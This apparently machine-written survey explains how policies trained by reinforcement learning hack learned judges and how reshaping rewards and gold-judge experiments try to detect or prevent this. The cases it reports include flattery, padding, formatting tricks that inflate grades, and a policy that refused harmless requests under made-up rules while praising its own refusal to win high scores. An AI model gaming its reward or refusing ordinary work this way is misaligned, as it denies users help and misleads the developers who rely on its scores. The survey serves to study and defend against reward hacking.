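# Reshaping the reward landscape of a learned judge to prevent reward hacking: methods and evidence

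## What a learned judge's reward landscape is, and how a policy exploits it

A learned judge is a model that scores another model's outputs. Developers use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and shifts towards those that score well. Language models go through this stage after learning to predict text. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judge has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers need a judge because human ratings are expensive and no simple program can check whether an explanation is clear or a reply tactful.

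The policy is the model being trained. The judge's score is a proxy for true quality, which nobody can usually observe directly, so experimenters use the score of a stronger judge, called a gold judge, in its place. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy score by moving the policy towards outputs that score high without being good. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute wordiness, flattery and invented reasoning to it. If training continues, it may reach overoptimisation, where the proxy score still rises while true quality falls. Several families of methods try to prevent this by reshaping the scores used to train the policy, so that training no longer rewards bad outputs.

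### How a judge learns to score

The usual raw material is a pile of comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The judge is generally a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. To connect such numbers with the labeller's choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the judge's score, the probability of the observed choice is

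$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

For example, a prompt asks why the sky is blue, and the labeller chooses an answer about the scattering of light over one about reflections from the sea. If the judge gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the probability it assigns to the labeller's choice is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. With the two scores swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and the correction to the gap would be a little more than twice as strong. If training widens the original gap from 0.8 to 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss never reaches zero, so widening the gap always reduces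 it a little further.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth and recommends testing a judge on held-out pairs, calibration and downstream results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people give the labels under time pressure, that reasonable labellers disagree, and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A judge that fits such labels perfectly also learns the labellers' mistakes.

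Developers can also skip the preference training and prompt an existing language model to grade. One widely used prompt, which Lambert reproduces, asks for an impartial comparison of two answers and a verdict of A, B or a tie, and tells the grader to ignore the answers' length and order. A numerical score is more convenient for reinforcement learning. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model a maths problem, the correct answer and the policy's response with its reasoning, and had it score the response from 1 to 5 for correctness. A prompted judge has no preference training of its own from which to learn labellers' errors, but Wang and colleagues note that its scores carry over the blind spots and linguistic biases of the underlying model.

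### What the policy maximises

Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, where $\theta$ is the long list of numbers (the parameters) that training adjusts. The standard objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The expectation is the average proxy score of the responses the policy generates. The other term, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

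This objective has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use in *Reward Bias Substitution*:

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Under the formula, a high enough score can make even a very rare response likely. With $\beta = 1$, a response that the reference model writes a million times less often than another becomes equally likely once it scores about 14 points higher. In the language-model experiment of Lamparth and colleagues, $\beta$ was 0.02, so a lead of less than 0.3 points would be enough. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Bradley-Terry training uses only the gaps between scores for responses to the same prompt, but the size of those gaps affects the policy, so two judges that rank every pair alike can still produce different policies.

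Nobody can compute the solution directly because there are far too many possible responses, so training approaches it in small steps by policy gradient. The policy writes some responses, the judge scores them, and the algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to make each response more or less probable in proportion to a number. Most algorithms calculate this number by subtracting a baseline from the score. Without a baseline, if every response scored between 7 and 9, the algorithm would push every response up, and noise would obscure the useful differences between them. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the baseline is the group's average score.

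Suppose four responses score 2, 3, 3 and 8. Subtracting the average of 4 gives −2, −1, −1 and +4, so the training step makes the last response more likely and the other three less likely. If the 8 was the judge's error, the only response being reinforced is the one the judge got wrong. The error also raised the average, which turned training against the two responses that scored 3, though they may have been sound. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the average direction of the step, provided the baseline does not depend on the response being scored. Subtracting a baseline therefore does not cause this problem, and some algorithms meet Lambert's condition by leaving each response's own score out of its average.

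### Two landscapes

The reward landscape over outputs is a terrain in which each point is a possible response to one prompt, similar responses are close together, and the height is the judge's score. A false peak is a region where the judge's score is high but true quality is not. Sharpness is how much the score drops when the response changes slightly. The landscape therefore depends on how distance between responses is measured. Ackermann and colleagues concede that this distance is hard to define for language models, and suggest measuring it by closeness of meaning, for instance in the model's own internal representation. By that measure, two answers with the same content but different formatting are close together.

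Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$, so it climbs a second landscape, separate from the one over individual responses. Each position is a setting of $\theta$, and the height is the average score of the responses the policy would write with that setting. A response with a huge score but almost no probability adds next to nothing to this average, so a spike can have little effect for most of a training run, then dominate it once the policy happens to write that response a few times. A single step in $\theta$ also shifts the probability of countless responses at once.

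*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a judge's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, from its reward variance, the spread of its scores over the responses the current policy is likely to write. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge could rank ten likely responses perfectly but score them from 0.500 to 0.509, leaving the landscape over the policy's parameters nearly flat. The paper proves a lower bound on the time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward. This bound grows in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance, so reducing the variance to a thousandth makes the bound ten times longer. The same judge can also produce a steep landscape for one policy and a flat one for another, because the two policies write different responses.

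In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with high variance sometimes produced a better policy than training on the ground-truth reward. Reshaping that flattens the scores may therefore remove a false peak, but it may also remove the slope that the policy needs to learn.

### Where false peaks come from

Preference comparisons only partly determine what a judge learns to reward. If the longer answer was also the better one in most training pairs, a judge that measures quality and a judge that counts words will fit the data about equally well. Lamparth and colleagues stress that many scoring functions explain the same preferences and that a larger sample alone does not show which is right.

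Judges learn to reward features that only correlated with quality in the training data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes length and the number of paragraphs among these features. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured several such features in five judges, four of them near the top of the field. When a correct answer opened with an admission of doubt, the judges' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average, and all five scored a blunt wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. Changing the position of the right option in a list changed the results by between 2 and 28%. The oldest judge favoured long-winded answers, as expected, but several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that bias, overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

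A policy also changes during training, and after a while it writes things unlike anything in the comparisons used to train the judge. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation pushes the policy into regions that the judge's training data barely covered, where surface features dominate the score. Average accuracy offers little protection because, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), optimisation concentrates where the judge's error is large and positive, meaning where it greatly overrates the output.

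The mistake can't be detected from the score afterwards either. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that genuine and exploitative responses overlap heavily at scores above 0.85. In that range, it counts 32 genuine and 74 exploitative responses in a test of flattery, 10 and 109 in a test of padding, and 2 and 303 in a coding test.

### Narrow and broad false peaks

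A false peak is narrow if a small change to the output loses the high score. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small policy on school maths problems with a prompted judge and no safeguard. The judge's scores rose sharply, accuracy on test problems peaked early, and the outputs filled with superfluous brackets and new HTML tags. (A larger policy trained with the same sort of judge fell from 37.5% of problems correct to 1.9%.) The brackets presumably produced the high scores, so the same wrong answer without them should score lower, which would make this peak narrow.

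A false peak is broad if a general strategy earns the score, because the output can then vary a lot without losing it. Agreeing with the user is a common example. Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the response agrees. The response can be short or long, warm or dry, and a judge that overrates agreement will overrate every version. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a judge gave the right answer its top score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. With the suggestion added, the judges favored the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63% of cases, depending on the judge.

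A peak's width is a matter of degree. It describes how far the high score extends around a single output, not how many prompts a trick works on. Brackets may raise the score on every problem in the set and still form a narrow peak on each. It is less clear how often broad peaks occur in practice. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they may exist but saw none in their experiments.

### Where designers can intervene

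A designer can change the score of a single output, for instance by comparing it with the scores of slight variations, or by subtracting a penalty for a known fault. A penalty is the obvious fix, but it can cause new problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy of 3 billion parameters for 600 steps and subtracted 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (word fragments) of length. The responses became shorter, but they also became more confident in tone and less accurate on open factual questions, while multiple-choice results held steady. Neither the rise in confidence nor the loss of accuracy occurred without the penalty. Once length was no longer rewarded, the policy moved towards confident responses, which the judge also scored highly.

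Designers can also change the entire score scale. Capping or bending it reduces the reward for the very highest scores while leaving the order of outputs largely intact. Earlier in the process, they can change the judge's loss or training data so that fewer false peaks form. They can combine scores from several judges, which helps to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Or they can leave the scores alone and change the policy's update so that training avoids steep regions of the parameter landscape and settles in flatter ones.

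The KL penalty leaves the reward landscape unchanged and limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. In the formula for the exact solution, a false peak keeps its full height and is offset only by its low probability under the reference model. This works against strange outputs far from the reference model, provided $\beta$ is high enough, but it also holds the policy back from good outputs at the same distance. It does much less against flattery, because a policy whose reference model already flatters users can reach that peak without moving far. Changing the policy's update is the closest method to the KL penalty, since neither alters the judge, but it penalizes steepness rather than distance, so the policy can still move any distance where the slope is gentle.

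## How to test whether reshaping worked

The proxy score cannot show whether reshaping worked. It rises in training whether the policy's answers improve or the policy moves onto a false peak, and reshaping changes its scale, so scores from before and after are not comparable. Experimenters need a separate measure of quality that is not used in the reward. They could use human ratings, but people would have to rate outputs at many points in every run, for every method and repeat. Nearly all earlier studies of overoptimisation therefore used a synthetic stand-in for human raters, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). The usual stand-in is a gold judge.

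### The gold-judge experiment

The design comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took an existing judge with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. The experiment then had four steps:

1. The gold judge scored pairs of responses to the same prompt and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, which produced 100,000 labelled comparisons.
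2. Smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from up to 90,000 of these comparisons.
3. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters trained on the scores of one smaller judge.
4. The gold judge scored the policy's outputs as training went on, and these scores never reached the policy.

The gold judge supplied the labels, so any gap between the two scores is the smaller judge's error, and the experimenters can measure it as often as they like. They deliberately make the gold judge much larger. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture, and a small judge copying a much larger one has a similar limitation.

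The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the policy's movement by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. In reinforcement learning the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the initial policy, and the logarithm is natural. A higher $\alpha$ means more gain per unit of distance, and $\beta$ sets how fast that gain shrinks as $d$ grows. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty.) The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, so the peak is where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at $d = e \approx 2.72$, where the gain is 1.36. The gain returns to zero where $\log d = \alpha/\beta = 2$, at $d \approx 7.39$, and beyond that the policy is worse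 than before training.

The formula was fitted to data, and Gao and colleagues say that it probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. It held up fairly well when *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate judge. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold measure, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

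### Raising the peak or delaying the fall

The curve helps to separate methods that look alike on a chart of final scores. Here are three invented cases, all calculated from the formula:

| | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Peak at $d$ | Gain at peak | Back to zero at $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 7.39 |
| Method A | 1 | 0.4 | 4.48 | 1.79 | 12.18 |
| Method B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.79 | 1.14 | 10.31 |

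Method A produces a better policy than plain training can at any point. Method B peaks later than plain training but at a lower gain, which might happen if reshaping flattened the reward slopes that lead to real improvement along with those that don't. At $d = 6$, Method B has a gain of 0.97 against 0.62 for plain training, so a single late measurement would hide its lower peak.

A method can also raise the final score without changing the curve, by slowing the policy down. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Suppose plain training adds 0.005 to $d$ at each step and some method halves that. After 1,200 steps, the plain run is at $d = 6$ with a gain of 0.62, and the slowed run is at $d = 3$ with a gain of 1.35. The slowed run's final gain is more than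 twice as large, but stopping the plain run at about step 540 would have given a gain of 1.36.

### What makes a comparison fair

Comparing methods at equal training steps favours slow ones, so experimenters should also compare them at equal KL. But KL can mislead when the optimisers differ. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the judge picks the one it scores highest, with no further training. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL to raise or lower the gold score by the same amount, so they concluded that KL should not be used to compare different optimisers. Reshaping methods that change the policy's update may have the same problem, since the same KL may reflect different amounts of optimisation with and without them. Gao and colleagues' two optimisers looked more alike when the gold score was plotted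 against the proxy score. That plot works for a reshaped reward only if the original judge supplies the proxy score for both the policy trained with reshaping and the one trained without it.

The baseline also needs tuning, especially its stopping point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, because the score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They add that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. Still, a new method should beat plain training at its best checkpoint, since a baseline left to run until it collapses is very easy to beat.

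Best and final scores can give opposite impressions. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-judge experiment with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and they trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. Among judges that gave a score without reasoning first, larger ones generally led to a higher peak in the gold score and a later fall, but every policy showed severe reward hacking by the end of training. A KL penalty, tried at four weights with the largest of these judges, did not prevent it. Reporting only the best checkpoints would therefore favor the larger judges, even though the final checkpoints give little reason to use them. The final score is often closer to what a developer would get, because a developer without a gold judge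 doesn't know when to stop training.

Competing methods also need equal amounts of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of that number. That term rises by only 40% while the data grows 500-fold, but this is enough to make a method that retrains its judge on fresh labels look better than it is. The paper's theory also implies that the KL a policy can safely reach grows with the logarithm of the data, so a KL limit tuned for one dataset may be wrong for another. The experiments used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled responses; policy training was left to later work.

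Whether a policy finds an exploit in a given run depends partly on which responses it happens to sample, so a run can avoid hacking by luck. If a third of unprotected runs end in hacking, three runs with a useless method will all avoid it about 30% of the time. Both the method and its baseline therefore need several runs with different random seeds.

### Why benchmark accuracy does not measure exploitability

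Testing the judge alone takes much less compute than training a policy, but it may not show how good the resulting policy will be. Standard benchmarks use a fixed set of response pairs and count how often the judge ranks the better one higher. These responses mostly come from other models, whereas training applies the judge only to the policy's own outputs. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the two differ a lot. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a judge's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and judges of similar accuracy produced quite different policies.

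However, scores on the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) strongly predicted how well judges did in best-of-$n$ sampling. For reinforcement learning, *RewardBench 2* found that it also mattered whether the policy and judge descended from the same model. These results are compatible with the earlier findings. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the judge only sees responses from an unchanged policy, which resemble those in a benchmark. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so its responses become less like those in the benchmark.

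In the most direct comparison, Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect, before training any policy on it. Two judges of the same size that reasoned before scoring reached 85.9 and 85.1. Policies trained on the first earned high scores from the gold judge, but policies trained on the second earned high scores only from the second judge itself. A larger judge that didn't reason, but used grading criteria written by the gold judge, reached 89.7, and policies trained on it also learned to hack it.

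In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained the same policies against two related judges on hard maths problems. The policies exploited the more accurate judge (97.9%) in all three runs, but the less accurate judge (93.3%) in only one.

Perturbation tests come closer to measuring exploitability. The tester changes a response in a way that should either leave its score alone or lower it, then checks whether the judge scores it accordingly. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, built a tool that generates such tests. It alters the layout, paraphrases the text, makes it longer or shorter, repeats the same request, and rewrites responses so that the correct verdict flips. They tried it on four judges and four benchmarks, and no judge was reliable on all four benchmarks. They tested changes to blank lines, spacing and indentation on three of the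 benchmarks, and on two of them these changes produced the lowest average results, below those for paraphrases. Most of the benchmarks had only ten items per test, so a single changed verdict there moves a result by ten percentage points.

A much larger test comes from robotics, where models that process images and text score recordings of a robot against a stated goal. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, kept 2,390 recordings fixed and reworded the goals in more than 21,000 ways. When the rewording turned an action into a description of the desired result, or the reverse, some general-purpose models gave more than half of the recordings both a failing and a passing score. Two smaller judges trained on robot data did so for at most 11% of recordings. Among judges with similar average error, the more stable ones picked better recordings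 in a best-of-$n$ test. A policy can't reword its own goal, though, so this instability is more a source of noise in the reward than something the policy can exploit.

A language model controls the layout and wording of its responses, and a large change in score after a harmless edit to either is direct evidence that the reward landscape is sharp. But a judge that gives every response a 7 passes every such test, so testers also need edits that should flip the verdict, to check that the judge can still tell good responses from bad. Broad false peaks also pass, because a paraphrase of a flattering answer is still flattering. If testers edit only ordinary responses, the results cover only the part of the landscape where the policy starts, so it makes sense to repeat the tests on outputs from the end of training.

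### Testing the gold judge itself

Gao and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their design. The gold judge's scores may not match what people want, and the experiment cannot detect the mismatch. Different judges may also make the same mistakes. If the gold judge and the proxy overrate the same outputs, optimizing toward those outputs raises both scores and the experiment appears to succeed.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accidental case. In a sweep of 16 training runs, one policy with 4 billion parameters trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o decided whether each answer matched the reference answer. GPT-4o also graded the evaluation, which included questions from another set, SimpleQA. Judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more. None of the other 15 runs did anything similar.

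Su then searched the responses for the reference answers. In a snapshot of 150 SimpleQA questions from the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses. Su doesn't explain why this rate is so far below the 95% on the training curve. Only 6.7% of all responses contained the reference answer, and 85% of the accepted ones did not. A text search misses correct answers that are worded differently, but for the policy before this training, it found the reference in 8.0% of responses when GPT-4o accepted 5.3%, so such misses are unlikely to explain the gap.

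Grading the same responses five times didn't help, as GPT-4o accepted between 32% and 34% each time. The responses had acquired headings, bullet points and sections of invented background, so Su had GPT-4o add structure to other policies' answers without changing their content. Their judged accuracy rose by 7 to 13 points, which shows that layout affects this judge's grades. Layout probably isn't the whole explanation, because even when a stronger model did the reformatting, the other policies reached at most 22% on SimpleQA, compared with 31% for the hacked policy.

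Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and has not seen the problem since. This is weak evidence for the new prompt, because only one run in 16 went wrong under the old one and there was no controlled comparison. The clearer lesson is that a test can miss reward hacking when the model that provided the reward also grades the test. Here the same model did both, and without the text search the run would have looked like a great success.

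A separate, stronger gold judge is not enough either, as the other half of Liu and colleagues' experiment shows. Some of their smaller judges learned to reason before scoring by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. With these judges, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly, and did not fall. Researchers would usually take this result to mean that the method had solved reward hacking.

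The outputs were in fact worthless. In all 100 that the researchers read, the policy they examined refused a harmless request, made up a rule that forbade it, and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. The gold judge already had instructions to look for manipulation, and several attempts to strengthen them failed. The strategy also carried over to Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs. The 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% there in creative writing, ahead of several much larger models, but only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts.

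So the high gold scores did not reflect quality in this policy, possibly because of how the judges learned. When judges of the same sizes learned to reason without seeing the gold judge's reasoning, the policy still hacked them, but its gold score stayed low and exposed the problem. A proxy that copies the gold judge closely may also copy its blind spots, and then a policy trained to raise the proxy's score can find outputs that the gold judge overrates too. A person reading a few dozen outputs would have noticed the problem. It is unclear whether an evaluator from another model family would have, since both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI.

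Some test designs rely less on one model's absolute score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* compares saved versions of the policy and converts the win rates into Elo ratings, though something still has to pick the winners. Where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, it can replace the gold judge. Even an accurate overall measure can miss a problem. In robot training with a learned visual reward, *CriticHack* (2026) found that task success could rise while one specific kind of failure became more common. Experimenters would miss this if they looked only for a fall in the gold score, so they also need to count the particular failures they are worried about.

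### Predicting which flaws a policy will find

All these tests take place during or after training. Lyu and colleagues asked whether an audit before training can predict which of a judge's known flaws a policy will exploit. They used maths problems, with a judge that compared the policy's answer with the reference and a hidden program that checked whether the answer was actually correct. They studied 14 patterns of empty or manipulative answers that some judges accept as correct.

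Training can only reinforce a pattern that the policy produces and the judge rewards. They therefore calculated each pattern's exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step, by multiplying the share of the starting policy's responses that contained the pattern, the share of problems on which the judge accepted it, and the number of responses in each step (256). A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy writes once in 10,000 responses has an exposure of about 0.02. A pattern that the judge accepts only 30% of the time but the policy writes in 3% of responses is more dangerous, with an exposure of 2.3.

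Of 36 runs with seven judges, 12 ended in exploitation. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in 6 and the highest production rate in 2. In six further runs, the factors favored different patterns. Predictions were recorded in advance, and those based on exposure were correct in all six. Exposure predicts later changes less well. In several runs, a second pattern, which the judge accepted more often, later displaced the first.

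Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. This version of GRPO divides the difference between each response's score and the group average by the spread of scores in the group, so an accepted response gets more weight when fewer responses are accepted. If the judge accepts two responses out of eight, each gets a weight of 1.62. If it accepts six, each gets 0.54. A reshaping method tested on easy prompts may therefore look safe only because exploitation would not have occurred without it either.

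The audit can help judge repairs. Lyu and colleagues found that blocking the pattern a judge accepted most often did not change which pattern took hold first in either of two runs. When they blocked the pattern that had taken hold first, another replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later. Because the policy may soon find another exploit after one is blocked, a test should continue well past the point where the original would have appeared.

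The evidence comes from a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers had to plant the 14 patterns in it. Without this, the policy produced any of them in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, too few for exploitation to begin within a 300-step run. An audit of this kind also covers only flaws that somebody has already listed, so it would have missed the style that Su's policy arrived at, which nobody had listed.

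## Scoring an output by its neighbourhood

A narrow false peak loses its high score when the output changes slightly, so a designer can remove it by scoring each output together with its neighbours. The judge needs no retraining. Average smoothing replaces an output's score with the mean score over small random changes. Worst-case smoothing replaces it with the lowest score within a fixed distance:

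$$r_{\text{avg}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[r(x+\epsilon)\big], \qquad r_{\text{worst}}(x) = \min_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} r(x+\epsilon).$$

Here $x$ is the output, $r(x)$ is the judge's score and $\epsilon$ is a change to the output. The typical size of the random changes is $\sigma$, and $\rho$ is the distance within which worst-case smoothing searches for a low score.

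### Three peaks on a line

Suppose the outputs are points on a line and every peak has the bell shape $h\,e^{-x^2/2w^2}$, with height $h$ and width $w$. Averaging lowers the top of such a peak to $hw/\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}$, and the worst score within $\rho$ of the top is $h\,e^{-\rho^2/2w^2}$. With $\sigma$ and $\rho$ both set to 0.3, three peaks come out as follows:

| Peak | Height | Width | Average score at the top | Worst score near the top |
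|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Narrow false | 2 | 0.05 | 0.33 | almost 0 |
| Broad false | 2 | 1 | 1.92 | 1.91 |

Before smoothing, both false peaks were twice as high as the true one. After smoothing, the narrow false peak is well below the true peak, but the broad one is still twice as high. Changing $\sigma$ or $\rho$ would not help, because the true peak and the broad false peak have the same width and so shrink by the same factor. Smoothing removes only narrow peaks, whether they are false or true.

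Averaging the nearby scores and taking the worst one give different results when a narrow peak is very high. If the narrow false peak had a height of 6, its average score would be 0.99, still higher than the true peak's, but its worst nearby score would remain almost zero.

The two kinds of smoothing also differ when outputs can vary in many directions. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of about 786,000 numbers. A random change of total length 0.3 is spread over all of them and moves the image only about 0.0003 in any one direction, so a peak that is narrow in a single direction would keep almost all its height. Worst-case smoothing applies the whole 0.3 in the direction that lowers the score most.

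### Randomised smoothing of classifiers

Average smoothing comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier give the wrong answer by changing an image too slightly for a person to see. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, added random noise to many copies of an image, ran the classifier on each copy and returned the most common answer.

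When there are two possible classes, this method guarantees that no change to the image smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the answer, where $p$ is the probability, above a half, that a noisy copy falls into the more likely class, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, that distance is 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also cite a later result for any function with values between 0 and 1, which would include a judge with bounded scores. It implies that an average score of 0.9 cannot fall below 0.78 within a distance of $\sigma/2$, however sharply the original scores vary.

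Making a classifier more stable also makes it less accurate. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, a classifier smoothed with noise of 0.25 got 67% of images right, and for 49% of images the correct answer was guaranteed to stay the same under any change to the image of length up to 0.5. With noise of 1.0, the classifier got 44% right.

### Flattening the scores of an image judge

In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) applied worst-case smoothing to a judge's scores during training. Their policy is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image. Their main judge is HPSv2, a network trained on people's preferences to score an image against a text prompt.

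An image's score changes smoothly with its pixels, so the training algorithm can calculate how each pixel affects the score and pass this gradient back into the policy's parameters. The policy-gradient methods used for language models do not do this. Attackers use the same kind of pixel gradient to fool classifiers, and Kim and Sim treat reward hacking in image models as a form of adversarial attack.

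They measure sharpness by the average drop from an image's score to the lowest score nearby:

$$S_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big].$$

Finding the true minimum would require a search around every image. Kim and Sim instead take one step of length $\rho$ in the direction in which the score falls fastest:

$$S_1 \approx \mathbb{E}_x\left[r(x) - r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right)\right].$$

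For a small $\rho$, this drop is roughly $\rho$ times the steepness of the landscape at $x$. Gradient regularisation penalises a similar quantity, the steepness of the landscape over the policy's parameters.

The approximation works well on a single bell-shaped peak, where the fastest way down leads to the lowest point within reach. It fails at the exact top, where the gradient is zero and gives no direction. It can also miss a dip by stepping over it. Suppose two narrow false peaks like the one in the table stand 0.3 apart, and an output lies 0.02 past the top of the first, where the score is 1.85. A step of 0.3 lands 0.02 past the top of the second, where the score is also 1.85, so the measured sharpness is zero even though the score falls to 0.04 between the peaks.

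Kim and Sim report that the single step correlated better than several smaller steps with how well the judge's scores generalised. This may mean that local steepness is a better warning sign than the depth of the nearest dip, though they don't test that explanation.

### Perturbing the image and the policy

To train on flattened scores, Kim and Sim change each image in the direction that lowers its score most, then calculate the gradient from the changed image. On the line, an output might sit 0.1 to the left of a peak's top. If the peak is the narrow false one, the slope there is 10.8, which would pull the policy strongly towards the top. A step of 0.3 to the left reduces the slope, and so the pull, to practically zero. Near the true peak, the same step raises the slope from 0.10 to 0.37, which strengthens the pull towards good outputs.

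Kim and Sim can also perturb the policy's parameters. The algorithm finds the small parameter change that lowers the score most, generates an image with the changed parameters and calculates the gradient there. This comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a general training method that looks for parameter settings whose neighbours also perform well. Kim and Sim interpret the parameter perturbation as a second way to measure distance between images, in which two images are close if slightly different versions of the policy would produce them from the same starting noise. Images that are close in this sense can differ in shape or composition, which a small pixel change does not alter.

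The full method combines the two perturbations. Write $x_0(\theta)$ for the image that a policy with parameters $\theta$ generates from a given prompt and starting noise. The joint objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r\big(x_0(\theta+\epsilon_\theta)+\delta\big)\big], \qquad \delta = -\rho\,\frac{\nabla_{x_0} r}{\|\nabla_{x_0} r\|}, \qquad \epsilon_\theta = -\rho_\omega\,\frac{\nabla_\theta r}{\|\nabla_\theta r\|}.$$

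Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy generates an image, and the judge scores it.
2. The algorithm calculates the image change $\delta$ and the parameter change $\epsilon_\theta$ from that score.
3. The policy generates the image again with parameters $\theta+\epsilon_\theta$, and the algorithm adds $\delta$ to the result.
4. The judge scores this worsened image, and the algorithm uses the gradient of that score to update the original parameters $\theta$.

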